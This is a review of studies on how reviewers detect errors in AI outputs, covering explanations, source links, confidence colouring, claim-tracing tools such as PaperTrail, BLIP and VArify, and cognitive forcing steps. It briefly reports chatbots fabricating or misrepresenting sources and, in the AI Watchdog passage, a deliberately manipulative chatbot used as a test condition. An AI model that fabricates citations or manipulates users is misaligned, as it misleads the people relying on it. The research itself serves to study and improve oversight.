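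This supports Lyell and Coiera's view that people miss more errors when they have to find and combine a lot of information. But scattered evidence may not be the only reason. The location given for the capercaillie study, Alberta, was entirely wrong, whereas the false list of recommended actions began with feeding stations, which are close to what the article proposed. The list then added two invented measures, and a reviewer who confirmed the first item might have stopped there. The analysis also covers only five fields in each of three articles.

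The detection rates may be higher than they would be in everyday use, because some office reviewers will never open the material provided for checking, and the researchers excluded results from participants who didn't. They dropped a participant's results for an article if the participant never opened the PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the article's five answers. They also dropped results for articles completed in under 30 seconds, and replaced any participant who lost two or more articles. However, the participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues think professional data curators might be less inclined to accept an explanation.

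### Explanations with sources beside them

Each participant at CSIRO had only one aid, whereas many products show an explanation with links to its sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested that combination with 308 people. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, after seeing a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Every participant saw all four versions of the response.

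| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Disagreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding one to a bare answer lowered error detection by less than five points, compared with a gap of 34 points or more at CSIRO. The gap was probably larger at CSIRO because its other groups had text from the article, while people who saw a bare answer from Theta had nothing to check it against. Much of the harm at CSIRO may therefore have come from not having the article text rather than from reading the explanation.

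Adding an explanation to the links still reduced error detection by about nine points, but it also made people more likely to accept right answers. On these figures, showing both gives higher overall accuracy than links alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, as any usable extraction program would be. A designer who wants the highest accuracy would therefore keep the explanation, but might remove it if missed errors are the main concern.

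The links would probably have helped more if more people had used them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they hadn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't. Even people who opened a source still answered wrongly most of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. A reader who follows a link has to find the relevant sentence on the page, whereas CSIRO's readers were given the passage.

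Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that exposed the error. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People rejected the wrong answer 30.3% of the time after reading one of these explanations, compared with 16.7% for the consistent ones, so about 70% still agreed with an answer that its own explanation refuted. The contradictions arose by chance, and those three questions may simply have been easier. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them.

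### Getting people to open the evidence

People open evidence much more often when it appears in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and two short evidence documents. Participants could click to reveal each document in the same window. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the experiment with Theta, participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one.

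Warren and colleagues think the lower effort was one reason, and that fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering trivia. The explanations in their study also quoted the documents, which may have encouraged people to look at them. But people given a written explanation opened evidence less often. Without one, 83% opened all of it, compared with 57% of those whose explanation justified the verdict and 55% of those whose explanation described why the AI was more or less certain.

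Less checking didn't lead to measurably more overreliance. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without a written explanation, 39.5% with a justification and 32.1% with an account of its uncertainty, and the differences could be chance. These figures don't measure how often people caught errors, because the alternative to using the verdict was "do more research", which people could choose without having found an error. They also declined to use about a quarter of the AI's correct verdicts.

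In an earlier pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people consider the AI's verdict. When the evidence is short and close at hand, some reviewers may not need a verdict.

Explanations did the most harm at CSIRO, where they replaced the source. They did less harm where they accompanied links, and no detectable harm where the evidence was in the same window. The tasks differed too much to establish a firm pattern, but the results suggest that a tool with explanations should at least show the source text beside them. Some systems go further and link each claim in an answer to its own passage.

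### Colour-coded confidence

Reviewers can use a confidence score to decide where to look, though it gives no reason for or against an answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* by asking people to choose between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length. In a first experiment, participants used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. In that comparison, only 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable.

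This error resembles the rule errors in the emissions experiment because the number was real but measured the wrong thing. Asking again in different words or splitting the question into parts could help. All 11 people who made four or more queries received accurate answers and chose the right car. Most people who received a wrong answer to a single query had pasted in the whole question.

In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers coloured the measurements in the tool's answers according to the probability the model assigned to each number when generating it. Numbers at 50% or below were red, and in one version the rest were green. On the comparison where the tool was likely to err, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green.

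The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who saw the colours and had asked the tool to compare both cars directly, 15 of 31 followed up on the error-prone comparison, compared with 5 of 24 on an earlier comparison that the tool got right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up on either.

The researchers had made the colours unusually reliable. They put the true measurements into the model's prompt for every query except the first about the error-prone pair, so errors were likely to appear in red and asking again was likely to produce the right number. Even so, more than four in ten people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

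Ordinary software can't guarantee such a close match. Spatharioti and colleagues note that these probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated, and that training a model on human preferences can make calibration worse. The problem is more serious for organisations that use confidence thresholds to decide which values a person sees at all. If a model confidently reported the wrong kind of cargo space, a review screen would show the number in green. Using only red would avoid marking such a mistake as safe, and in this experiment the red-only version did almost as well.

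## Tracing each claim in an answer to its evidence

An AI's answer to a question about several documents may run to a few hundred words and contain both correct and incorrect sentences. A reviewer can check a single extracted value against one passage, but can't check a whole answer that way. Many tools therefore attach a source link to each sentence, and some researchers have tried to link each separate claim to its evidence.

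### What a link establishes

Suppose a user asks an AI model when a scientific paper came out, and the model correctly answers 2019 with a link beside the year. The link may lead nowhere, or to a passage that doesn't support the answer. Even if the passage does support it, the model may have got the answer from somewhere else.

| What happened | Link leads to a real passage | Passage supports the answer | Model used the passage |
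|---|---|---|---|
| The model read the date on the first page and linked to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model remembered the year from its training, then linked to the first page | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model remembered the year, then linked to a reference to another paper from 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| The model took the year from that reference by mistake and linked to it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model invented the link | No | No | No |

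*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a paper on helping people judge chatbot answers, cites research showing that chatbots can fabricate sources and misrepresent real ones. A reviewer can discover an invented link by clicking it and an irrelevant passage by reading it, but nothing on the screen shows whether the model used the passage.

Many tools that link answers to sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the statement depended on the passage. A model that can name Germany's capital without retrieval might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". That citation is neither correct nor faithful, although the document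 is real and the answer is right. According to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), most evaluations test only whether the passage supports the statement.

A reviewer checking one answer usually needs to know only whether the cited passage supports it. If the first page gives the year as 2019, then 2019 is right, even if the model didn't get it from that page. Faithfulness, or whether the model actually used the passage it cites, matters more for later documents. A model that relied on memory might still answer 2019 for a revised version dated 2022, and a reviewer who had seen many good citations would have little reason to expect the error.

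### How PaperTrail breaks an answer into claims

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares an answer with its sources claim by claim. It works with a fixed set of scientific papers, which it processes before anyone asks a question. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, goes through the papers paragraph by paragraph and lists their claims. Each claim must make a single checkable point, match the paragraph's meaning and make sense on its own. The software then searches the text for sentences similar in meaning to each claim and stores them as evidence for that claim.

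When a user asks a question, the model first writes an ordinary answer from the full papers. In a separate step, it splits the answer into claims and supporting statements. The software selects the stored claims relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with equivalent claims in the answer.

A claim in the answer may be unsupported if it matches no claim in the papers, and any claim in the papers without a match in the answer has been left out. The software also flags supporting statements in the answer whose similarity to the papers' evidence falls below 0.55, where 1 is the closest match. The researchers set this threshold low so that users wouldn't see too many warnings.

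Clicking a claim in the answer greys out unrelated text and highlights the matching claim from the papers, with its evidence, in a side panel. Claims the answer included appear on teal cards, and those it omitted appear on red cards. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covered.

The red cards can lead readers to findings that the answer doesn't mention. An ordinary source link can't, because it starts from a sentence in the answer. An answer about a proposed Mars base could have a perfect link for every sentence and still leave out the cost.

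Matching by similarity may miss a wrong number, however. One paper in the researchers' test describes a Mars settlement for 36 people. If an answer said 50, its sentence would still be nearly identical to the paper's and would probably score well above 0.55. The model that pairs the claims might detect the difference, but the researchers didn't measure how often it does.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well the model extracts claims. On 50 biomedical abstracts, it found 88% of the claims human annotators had marked. On 50 paragraphs from another collection, it found 62%, but an older language model had written the reference claims for that collection, so some may have been poor. A claim the model misses in a paper can't appear on a red card. Its absence can also make a sound statement in the answer look unsupported, and they acknowledge that users can't easily tell such a gap from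 a real error.

### What changed when researchers used it

Martin-Boyle and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written from four papers on Mars exploration. The first draft compared the papers. The second defended one of the papers against likely criticism from reviewers, as if the participant had written it. Participants could ask the AI questions while they edited, and the researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft.

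Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, in varying order. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer showed the source text in the side panel. This made it a stronger baseline than many commercial tools, which make the user open a separate page and find the passage.

| Average score | Source highlights | PaperTrail | p-value |
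|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

People trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but they changed about as much of its text and felt about as confident in the result as without it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the drafts because checking took too much effort in the time available. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one wrote that it had made them depend on the AI more. New questions took about 90 seconds to answer, and some people found the screen cluttered.

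The similarity score is a crude measure of behaviour. It counts changed words, ignoring common ones such as "the", so correcting one false number in a 300-word draft would lower it by about 0.01 or less. A participant who found and fixed three serious errors could score almost the same as one who changed nothing. The study found no sign that people rewrote more with PaperTrail. But the researchers didn't plant errors or grade the final texts, so it can't show what share of errors people caught or whether PaperTrail helped them catch more.

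The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge, participants may not have separated their opinion of the AI from their opinion of the interface. People who found an interface easier to use tended to trust the AI more, with a correlation of about 0.73 for both interfaces. PaperTrail was harder to use, so irritation with it may explain some of the lower trust.

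The researchers excluded another 12 people who completed the study. Some had rushed through without using the tools or typed gibberish, and others wrote that the delays had kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding them makes sense in a test of how the features work when people use them, but reviewers in a busy office may behave more like some of those excluded.

The researchers suggest showing only a simple cue at first, such as the coverage bar, and letting users open the details when they need them. That would reduce the clutter, but it would hide more of the evidence until users click.

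### Finding a passage that reproduces the answer

PaperTrail looks for text that resembles a claim. BLIP, the software presented in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026), instead looks for text from which the model gives the same answer again. It grew out of work with journalists who were extracting officers' names from police use-of-force records. The journalists' project covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and they often had to read documents dozens of pages long to check the model's answers.

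Suppose a model *L* reads a text *T* and gives the answer *A* to a question *Q*. A passage *P*, made up of sentences from *T*, is verifiable provenance if the same model gives an equivalent answer when it sees only that passage:

L(T, Q) = A and L(P, Q) = A′, where A′ means the same as A

The whole document meets this condition, so Lin and colleagues also require the passage to be minimal, meaning that removing any one sentence changes the answer. The sentences can come from different pages, so the passage can cover an answer that combines several facts.

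To find this passage, BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they resemble the question and answer together. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives its original answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible block counts.

The second stage trims the result. BLIP removes the last sentence and reruns the question. If the answer stays the same, it removes the next two sentences, then four. When a removal changes the answer, BLIP restores those sentences and goes back to removing one at a time. It repeats this until it can't remove anything more.

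Removing sentences one at a time from the whole document would be far too slow. For scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. The version of BLIP that Lin and colleagues recommend took about eight seconds, not counting some preparation of the document. Tracing an answer this way cost 1.3 times as much as producing it. The passage averaged 3.3% of the paper, compared with 11.3% for shorter medical texts.

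Lin and colleagues also tried asking a model which sentences its answer came from. Across five datasets, the sentences named by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reproduced its answer only 74% of the time. BLIP's passages always reproduce the answer, but only because BLIP keeps searching until it finds one that does. Reproducing an answer doesn't show that it is right, since a model can repeat a mistake.

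### When a sufficient passage is still the wrong one

Lin and colleagues give the example of a paper's publication year. A model given only a reference to another paper from the same year may produce the right year, so the reference passes BLIP's test without supporting the answer. Only a person can reliably tell whether a passage supports the answer, so BLIP can offer further passages until the user finds one that does. Finding up to five passages raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original answer.

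The test also doesn't establish which passage the model used when it read the whole document. It shows that a passage is enough to produce the answer, but several passages may each be enough. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training could answer "Berlin" after reading only about the city's nightlife.

Some questions don't suit the method. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and a model shown only the number 3 would give the same answer. BLIP could then return that single number as the evidence, which wouldn't help anyone check the calculation.

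Trimming could also remove evidence against an answer. The earlier emissions table lists 4,100 tonnes, with a footnote limiting the figure to European plants. A model that overlooked the footnote would answer 4,100 with or without it, so BLIP would cut the footnote as unnecessary. The reviewer would then see a short, convincing passage without the line that shows the answer is wrong.

Lin and colleagues asked eight people to judge answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and passages chosen by ordinary retrieval 3.1. They thought BLIP gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for retrieval.

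Participants sometimes wanted more text because a passage that was enough for the model was ambiguous to a person. One passage named a reporting officer under the heading "Use of force details" without making clear whether he had used force himself. In other cases BLIP included context that people didn't need, such as an earlier mention of Amazon when they already knew the document was counting Amazon's employees. Participants also wanted highlighting in longer passages, and Lin and colleagues suggest letting people expand or shorten a passage. An expand button could bring back the emissions footnote, but only if the reviewer suspected that something was missing.

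Participants given no passage typically tried about two keyword searches per question and skimmed around 18 matches. BLIP could save some of that work. But the study measured what people thought of the passages, not how many wrong answers they caught. In the CSIRO experiment, people found explanations useful but still missed most of the errors.

### Whether links lead to checking or just to trust

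A link can also make an answer more convincing to people who never open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, and each participant saw them with zero, one or five citations.

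Some participants saw citations that the researchers had found by running a web search on the finished answer, and others saw random citations from other people's questions. So even the relevant citations were not pages the model had used.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations were no more persuasive than one. The comparison treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so it probably overstates the certainty of this difference. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. The abstract reports that even random citations raised trust, but the main text directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55 and answers without citations scored 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance.

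"Checking" here meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and the study didn't record whether they opened the page. They gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Seeing an irrelevant address may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted, as Ding and colleagues had predicted.

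More recent evidence suggests that checking is still uncommon. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

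In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, links alone helped people reject more wrong answers, even though most participants never clicked one. The main argument against relying on links is that they could instead lead people to accept more wrong answers, because they may raise trust among everyone who sees them while only the few who check can discover a problem. Links also let someone else check an answer later, for example when a customer disputes it.

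Links seem worth having, but an organisation shouldn't count them as a check on their own. Before review, software could test whether each link works and flag passages that don't appear to support the claim. Putting the passage beside the claim should also lead more people to read it. To test this, the organisation could occasionally swap in an irrelevant passage and count how many reviewers report it.

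## Checking and repairing relationships drawn from a knowledge graph

A source link takes a reviewer to one passage, but a relationship inferred from a knowledge graph may depend on several facts from different papers. Suppose an AI reports that pineapple is bad for people with heart disease. The reviewer has to find out which chemical supposedly causes the harm, whether pineapple contains it, and whether the software looked up the right disease. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets food scientists inspect each of these steps and correct some of them.

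VArify draws on FoodAtlas, a knowledge graph mined from more than 155,000 scientific papers. It covers 10,270 foods, 193,763 chemicals and 3,177 diseases. Some of its triples record that a food contains a chemical. Others record that a chemical has a positive or negative correlation with a disease, meaning roughly that more of the chemical goes with more of the disease (positive) or less of it (negative). No triple connects a food directly to a disease, so any claim from the graph that links the two must be inferred from at least two triples. For example, FoodAtlas records that oat bran contains linoleic acid and that linoleic acid has a negative correlation with high cholesterol.

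### Where an error can enter

When a user asks whether honey helps with a cough, a language model rewrites the question to suit the FoodAtlas knowledge graph, as "Which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough?" It then breaks this into four to six smaller questions and sends each one either to the graph or to a separate model that answers from memory.

The model picks out the names of foods, chemicals and diseases in a question sent to FoodAtlas. In the entity-mapping step, ordinary software then looks for each name in the graph, comparing spelling rather than meaning. It keeps the ten closest entities and uses the top one, even if the match is poor. The model writes a database query with the chosen entities, and the database returns the matching triples. Finally, the model combines the results of all the smaller questions into one answer.

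Errors can occur in the answer, the retrieval or the graph. The model may write an answer that the retrieved facts don't support, or leave out an important fact. During retrieval, the software may run an irrelevant query or map a name to the wrong entity. The graph may lack a fact, or contain a triple that misrepresents the paper it came from. Comparing the answer with the retrieved triples can expose an unsupported claim, but not a false triple that the model repeated accurately.

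### A treatment recorded as an ingredient

Lee and colleagues explain the interface through an invented researcher, Alice, who asks which foods suit patients with heart disease. VArify first gives her a summary of the retrieved facts. She is surprised that the summary lists pineapple and banana as positively correlated with heart disease and that it lists no food with a beneficial chemical.

When the full answer appears, Alice clicks the word "pineapple" and VArify centres the graph on that entity. The graph lists ozone as an ingredient of pineapple and as positively correlated with pulmonary heart disease. Alice doesn't know whether the link between ozone and the disease is right. She knows that ozone is used in food processing and seldom occurs naturally in food, though, so she opens the record for the link between pineapple and ozone. The source sentence describes pineapple "treated with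 ozone", so whoever or whatever extracted the fact had apparently recorded a treatment as an ingredient.

Showing the source sentence beside the individual link exposes this error. The path from pineapple to ozone to heart disease looks the same whether its links are true or false. With only a reference to the paper, Alice would have had to find the sentence herself.

In a later study of VArify with six food scientists, one participant found the same kind of mistake. The participant doubted a triple stating that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries.

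Alice responds by removing pineapple from the material the model uses for its answer. Lee and colleagues describe controls for removing an entity or a group of entities, but none for removing a single relationship, so Alice also loses any correct facts about pineapple that the software retrieved.

### The wrong heart disease

Alice still wants to know why the answer contains no beneficial foods. A control panel lists the smaller questions and what each one returned. It shows that "What foods are negatively correlated with heart disease?" returned nothing because the software had mapped "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition that starts with a lung problem. The spelling comparison may have ranked that name higher because it contains the exact words "heart disease", whereas the broader entity is called "heart diseases".

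The panel also lists the other candidates. Alice selects "heart diseases" and reruns the search. This time VArify finds foods that contain curcumin and ellagic acid, which both have a negative correlation with heart disease in FoodAtlas.

This error also occurred in the study with food scientists. The participant who investigated the blueberries noticed that VArify had found few foods for heart disease, traced the problem to the same mapping and chose the same replacement. The participant said the new results made "so much more sense", but that doesn't prove the results were right.

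A list of alternatives helps only if the software recognises the name and the list contains the right entity. In an example from an earlier version of the interface, a user asked why spinach is good for gout. The software mapped gout correctly but never looked up spinach. The only sign of the error was a missing row in a table.

The errors involving ozone and heart disease also overlapped. Pineapple appeared in the results through its link to pulmonary heart disease, so correcting the disease might have removed pineapple from the answer. The false triple about ozone would then have remained in FoodAtlas without Alice seeing it.

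### What a repair leaves unchanged

Neither of Alice's corrections changes FoodAtlas, so other people who ask about pineapple can still retrieve the ozone triple, and those who ask about heart disease can get the same wrong mapping. VArify lets Alice repair her current answer, but a lasting correction requires a graph that users can edit, such as the public knowledge graph Wikidata.

An edit can also make the answer worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong edit can carry through to the new answer and reinforce what the user already believed, and that VArify doesn't check the new answer against the edit. Alice's repairs show how this could happen. She deleted two of the smaller questions because they were about what makes heart disease worse, and she wanted recommendations. But one food can contain both helpful and harmful chemicals, so without those questions the model could recommend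 a food without retrieving the evidence against it.

Alice's repaired answer also relies partly on foods that supposedly contain curcumin. Since FoodAtlas wrongly listed curcumin as a component of blueberries, she would need to check the source sentences for these foods too, but she has less reason to check them because the new results match her expectations.

### How people checked the evidence

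Before designing VArify, Lee and colleagues watched five graduate students, two in food science and three in computer science, use a plainer interface. It showed a chatbot beside a table of entity mappings and a table of triples. The researchers deliberately made the software less reliable, for example by having it choose at random among the three closest entities and confuse positive with negative correlations. The students knew that answers might contain errors.

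Participants generally read the answer first, then searched the tables for matching rows. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information", and another skipped checking when an answer matched expectations. Some assumed that the first rows were the most relevant, although the software had sorted them by type of relationship. They also took repeated names as a sign of importance. To follow a path from a food to a disease, they had to find its two links in separate rows of a table that could be long.

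VArify replaces the tables with a three-column graph that places chemicals between diseases and foods, so a user can follow a path across the screen. It groups related foods and chemicals into folders and highlights the entities in the answer. The researchers didn't test whether people check this graph more accurately than a table.

They tried VArify with five other graduate students and one senior researcher, all in food science. Each session lasted about an hour, and the researchers planted no errors. Participants found some problems by comparing different parts of the screen. One noticed that honey appeared in the answer but not in the graph, and concluded that the model had relied on its own knowledge. Another thought the graph was probably incomplete, so they didn't reject answers just because evidence was missing. That may well be sensible, but it means a reviewer can notice an unsupported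 claim and still accept it.

Neither study shows that people detect more errors with VArify. In the first, random choices in the software changed the number and type of errors from one session to the next. The second had no planted errors and no comparison group, so it could not produce a detection rate. Lee and colleagues do not claim better detection, and they call for a controlled comparison with planted errors.

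In the studies, Alice and the participant who checked the blueberries both opened the source sentence because a claim conflicted with what they knew. A false triple that sounded plausible would not have given them that reason to check. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding new relationships, because the most useful results are those the researcher doesn't already know.

### Showing the evidence before the answer

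To interrupt the habit of reading the answer first, VArify withholds the answer until users have seen the summary of retrieved facts and ticked a box to certify that they have reviewed the summary and checked the graph for errors. This is an example of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think or look at evidence before accepting an output.

The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers and asked them to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a suitable replacement. A simulated AI, which misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others had to ask for them, make their own choice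 first, or wait 30 seconds.

| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to bad advice. They didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, including those the AI got right, and participants found the designs more complex. They also reduced overreliance only when people were choosing which ingredient to replace. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the ingredient and its replacement together, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 26% of the time with a forcing step and 30% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

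Two of the steps gave people time to form a view without the AI's suggestion. VArify gives them a summary written by a language model, which could itself influence their view. Lee and colleagues recognise this risk, since the summary may omit or distort the retrieved facts. A closer match to the original experiment would show Alice the triples and ask her what they imply before giving her any AI text.

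One of VArify's six participants looked for answers in the graph before ticking the box, as the researchers had hoped. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. People can also tick the box without checking the graph.

More recent experiments give little reason to assume that any forcing step will help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans for five writing tasks, together with drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and some did both. The rest only clicked "Proceed".

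People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who considered a changed step. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance is too strong. Participants thought the changed-step prompt was more helpful.

A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the first. In the adjusted analysis, people prompted to look for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people with no prompt, although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of any group. People also appeared to do better on faulty plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the unadjusted result. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round in the second analysis, in which case its results would favour the assumptions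 prompt.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against a manipulative chatbot with 150 people in five groups. Participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without protection and 53.7% of the time with warnings that appeared during the conversation. Those who also had to write a response to the warning did not do detectably better than those without protection. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and resisting persuasion is different from checking a graph. Still, the result is a reason to test a simple warning before adding a compulsory step.

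### Experts and convincing diagrams

Showing people how an AI reached its answer can also make them trust it too much. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) observed 14 practitioners using LinkQ, a tool in which a language model turns questions into database queries. LinkQ draws each query as a diagram, describes the entities in it and shows which stage the model has reached. Participants used it to search Wikidata and a graph of cybersecurity threats. Eight rated their experience with knowledge graphs as 4 or 5 out of 5.

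The researchers told all participants that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, demonstrated an unexpected result and put caution icons beside the model's text. Some still found reasons to believe wrong answers. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for best picture in 2023, one participant thought the film was too old but wondered whether its sequel had won. When LinkQ wrongly returned no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

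Participants with more graph experience inspected the queries carefully, but tended to trust the answer if the query looked the way they expected. Before running the query, one was certain the answer would be correct. A query can have the right structure and still return a wrong answer, for instance if it refers to the wrong entity or the graph contains a false triple.

Li and colleagues attribute some of this trust to the visualisations, especially the diagram of the model's progress, which participants liked best. No group used LinkQ without the diagrams, so the study can't establish that the diagrams caused the trust. But neither expertise nor a general warning was enough to prevent it. All 14 participants also chose to read LinkQ's results in a table rather than as a graph, which raises a doubt about VArify's main display.

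Seven of the 14 participants used linked sources to check individual facts. For example, to find out where the 2019 Wimbledon winner was born, some opened LinkQ's entry for Novak Djokovic, confirmed that he had won that year and then checked his birthplace. Four participants sometimes accepted an answer without further checking.

### How errors add up along a path

Checking every link matters because a conclusion can fail at any of them. Suppose an AI recommends raspberries for heart disease on the basis of three links. It has mapped the disease to the right entity, the chemical has a negative correlation with that disease, and raspberries contain the chemical. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

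0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

The 90% is only an illustration, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure how accurate VArify's mappings are. The errors also may not be independent. Two links drawn from the same badly written paper, for example, might both be wrong. With three links that are each 90% reliable, the chance that the whole path is correct could be anywhere from 70%, if no two errors ever occur on the same path, to 90%, if they always occur together.

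The students who stopped after a few rows would miss many of these errors. If each link in a three-link path independently had a 10% chance of being false, about 271 of 1,000 paths would contain at least one false link. Suppose a reviewer detects 80% of the false links they examine and rejects any path in which they find one. They would catch about 80 of the 271 bad paths by checking one link in each path, and about 221 by checking all three.

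The calculation applies to the evidence, not directly to the conclusion. Raspberries could be good for the heart even if one of the links were false. The links could also all be true without supporting the recommendation, because raspberries might contain too little of the chemical to have any effect. Two of VArify's participants noticed that the graph lacked information about dosage, intake and concentration, which they needed to judge the relationships.

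### What the display should state

The errors in these studies suggest six things that a reviewer needs to see beside an inferred relationship. The table applies them to Alice's first answer.

| Information | In the pineapple example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a source stated it or the software inferred it | The software inferred the link between pineapple and heart disease from two triples | A conclusion that no paper states |
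| Direction | Ozone has a positive correlation with the disease | A harmful chemical presented as helpful |
| Qualifiers | The pineapple was "treated with" ozone, and the dose is missing | A fact that holds only in an experiment or at a high dose |
| Entity mapping | The software took "heart disease" to mean "pulmonary heart disease" | Evidence about the wrong disease |
| Path | Pineapple, ozone, pulmonary heart disease, with a source sentence for each link | One false link in a plausible chain |
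| Alternatives | "Heart diseases" was another possible match | A better match that the software passed over |

VArify provides much of this information, but users have to open or point at several parts of the screen to see it. For example, when it bundles relationships between groups into one line, the line doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative until the user points at it or expands the group. Direction and entity mapping take only a few words, so a designer could keep both always visible. Source sentences take more room, so they could open on request, although reviewers may then read only the ones they already doubt.

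Users also need to know which statements came from the graph and which came from the model's memory. In *LinkQ* (2024), an earlier evaluation of the LinkQ interface, one participant sometimes forgot which was which and suggested using different background colours to distinguish them. VArify's answers can combine both, and users have to compare the text with the graph to tell them apart.

A participant in the later LinkQ study asked about a film called *Poseidon* and wanted to see all the entities with that name that the model had chosen from. A display that shows only the chosen entity might look reasonable to someone who doesn't know there are others.

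Lee and colleagues chose not to give each relationship a single confidence score. The software can measure how closely two names match, but a close match doesn't show whether they refer to the same disease or whether the resulting answer is correct. Combining such measures into one number would suggest a reliability that nobody has established.

### What neither the software nor the reviewer knows

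Even when a display shows all six items, reviewers have a reason to check only if they know something relevant or the software has retrieved it. Alice could question the ozone in pineapple because she knew how processors use ozone, and she could investigate the missing beneficial foods because she expected to find some. When VArify retrieves something unfamiliar to her, she can at least read the source.

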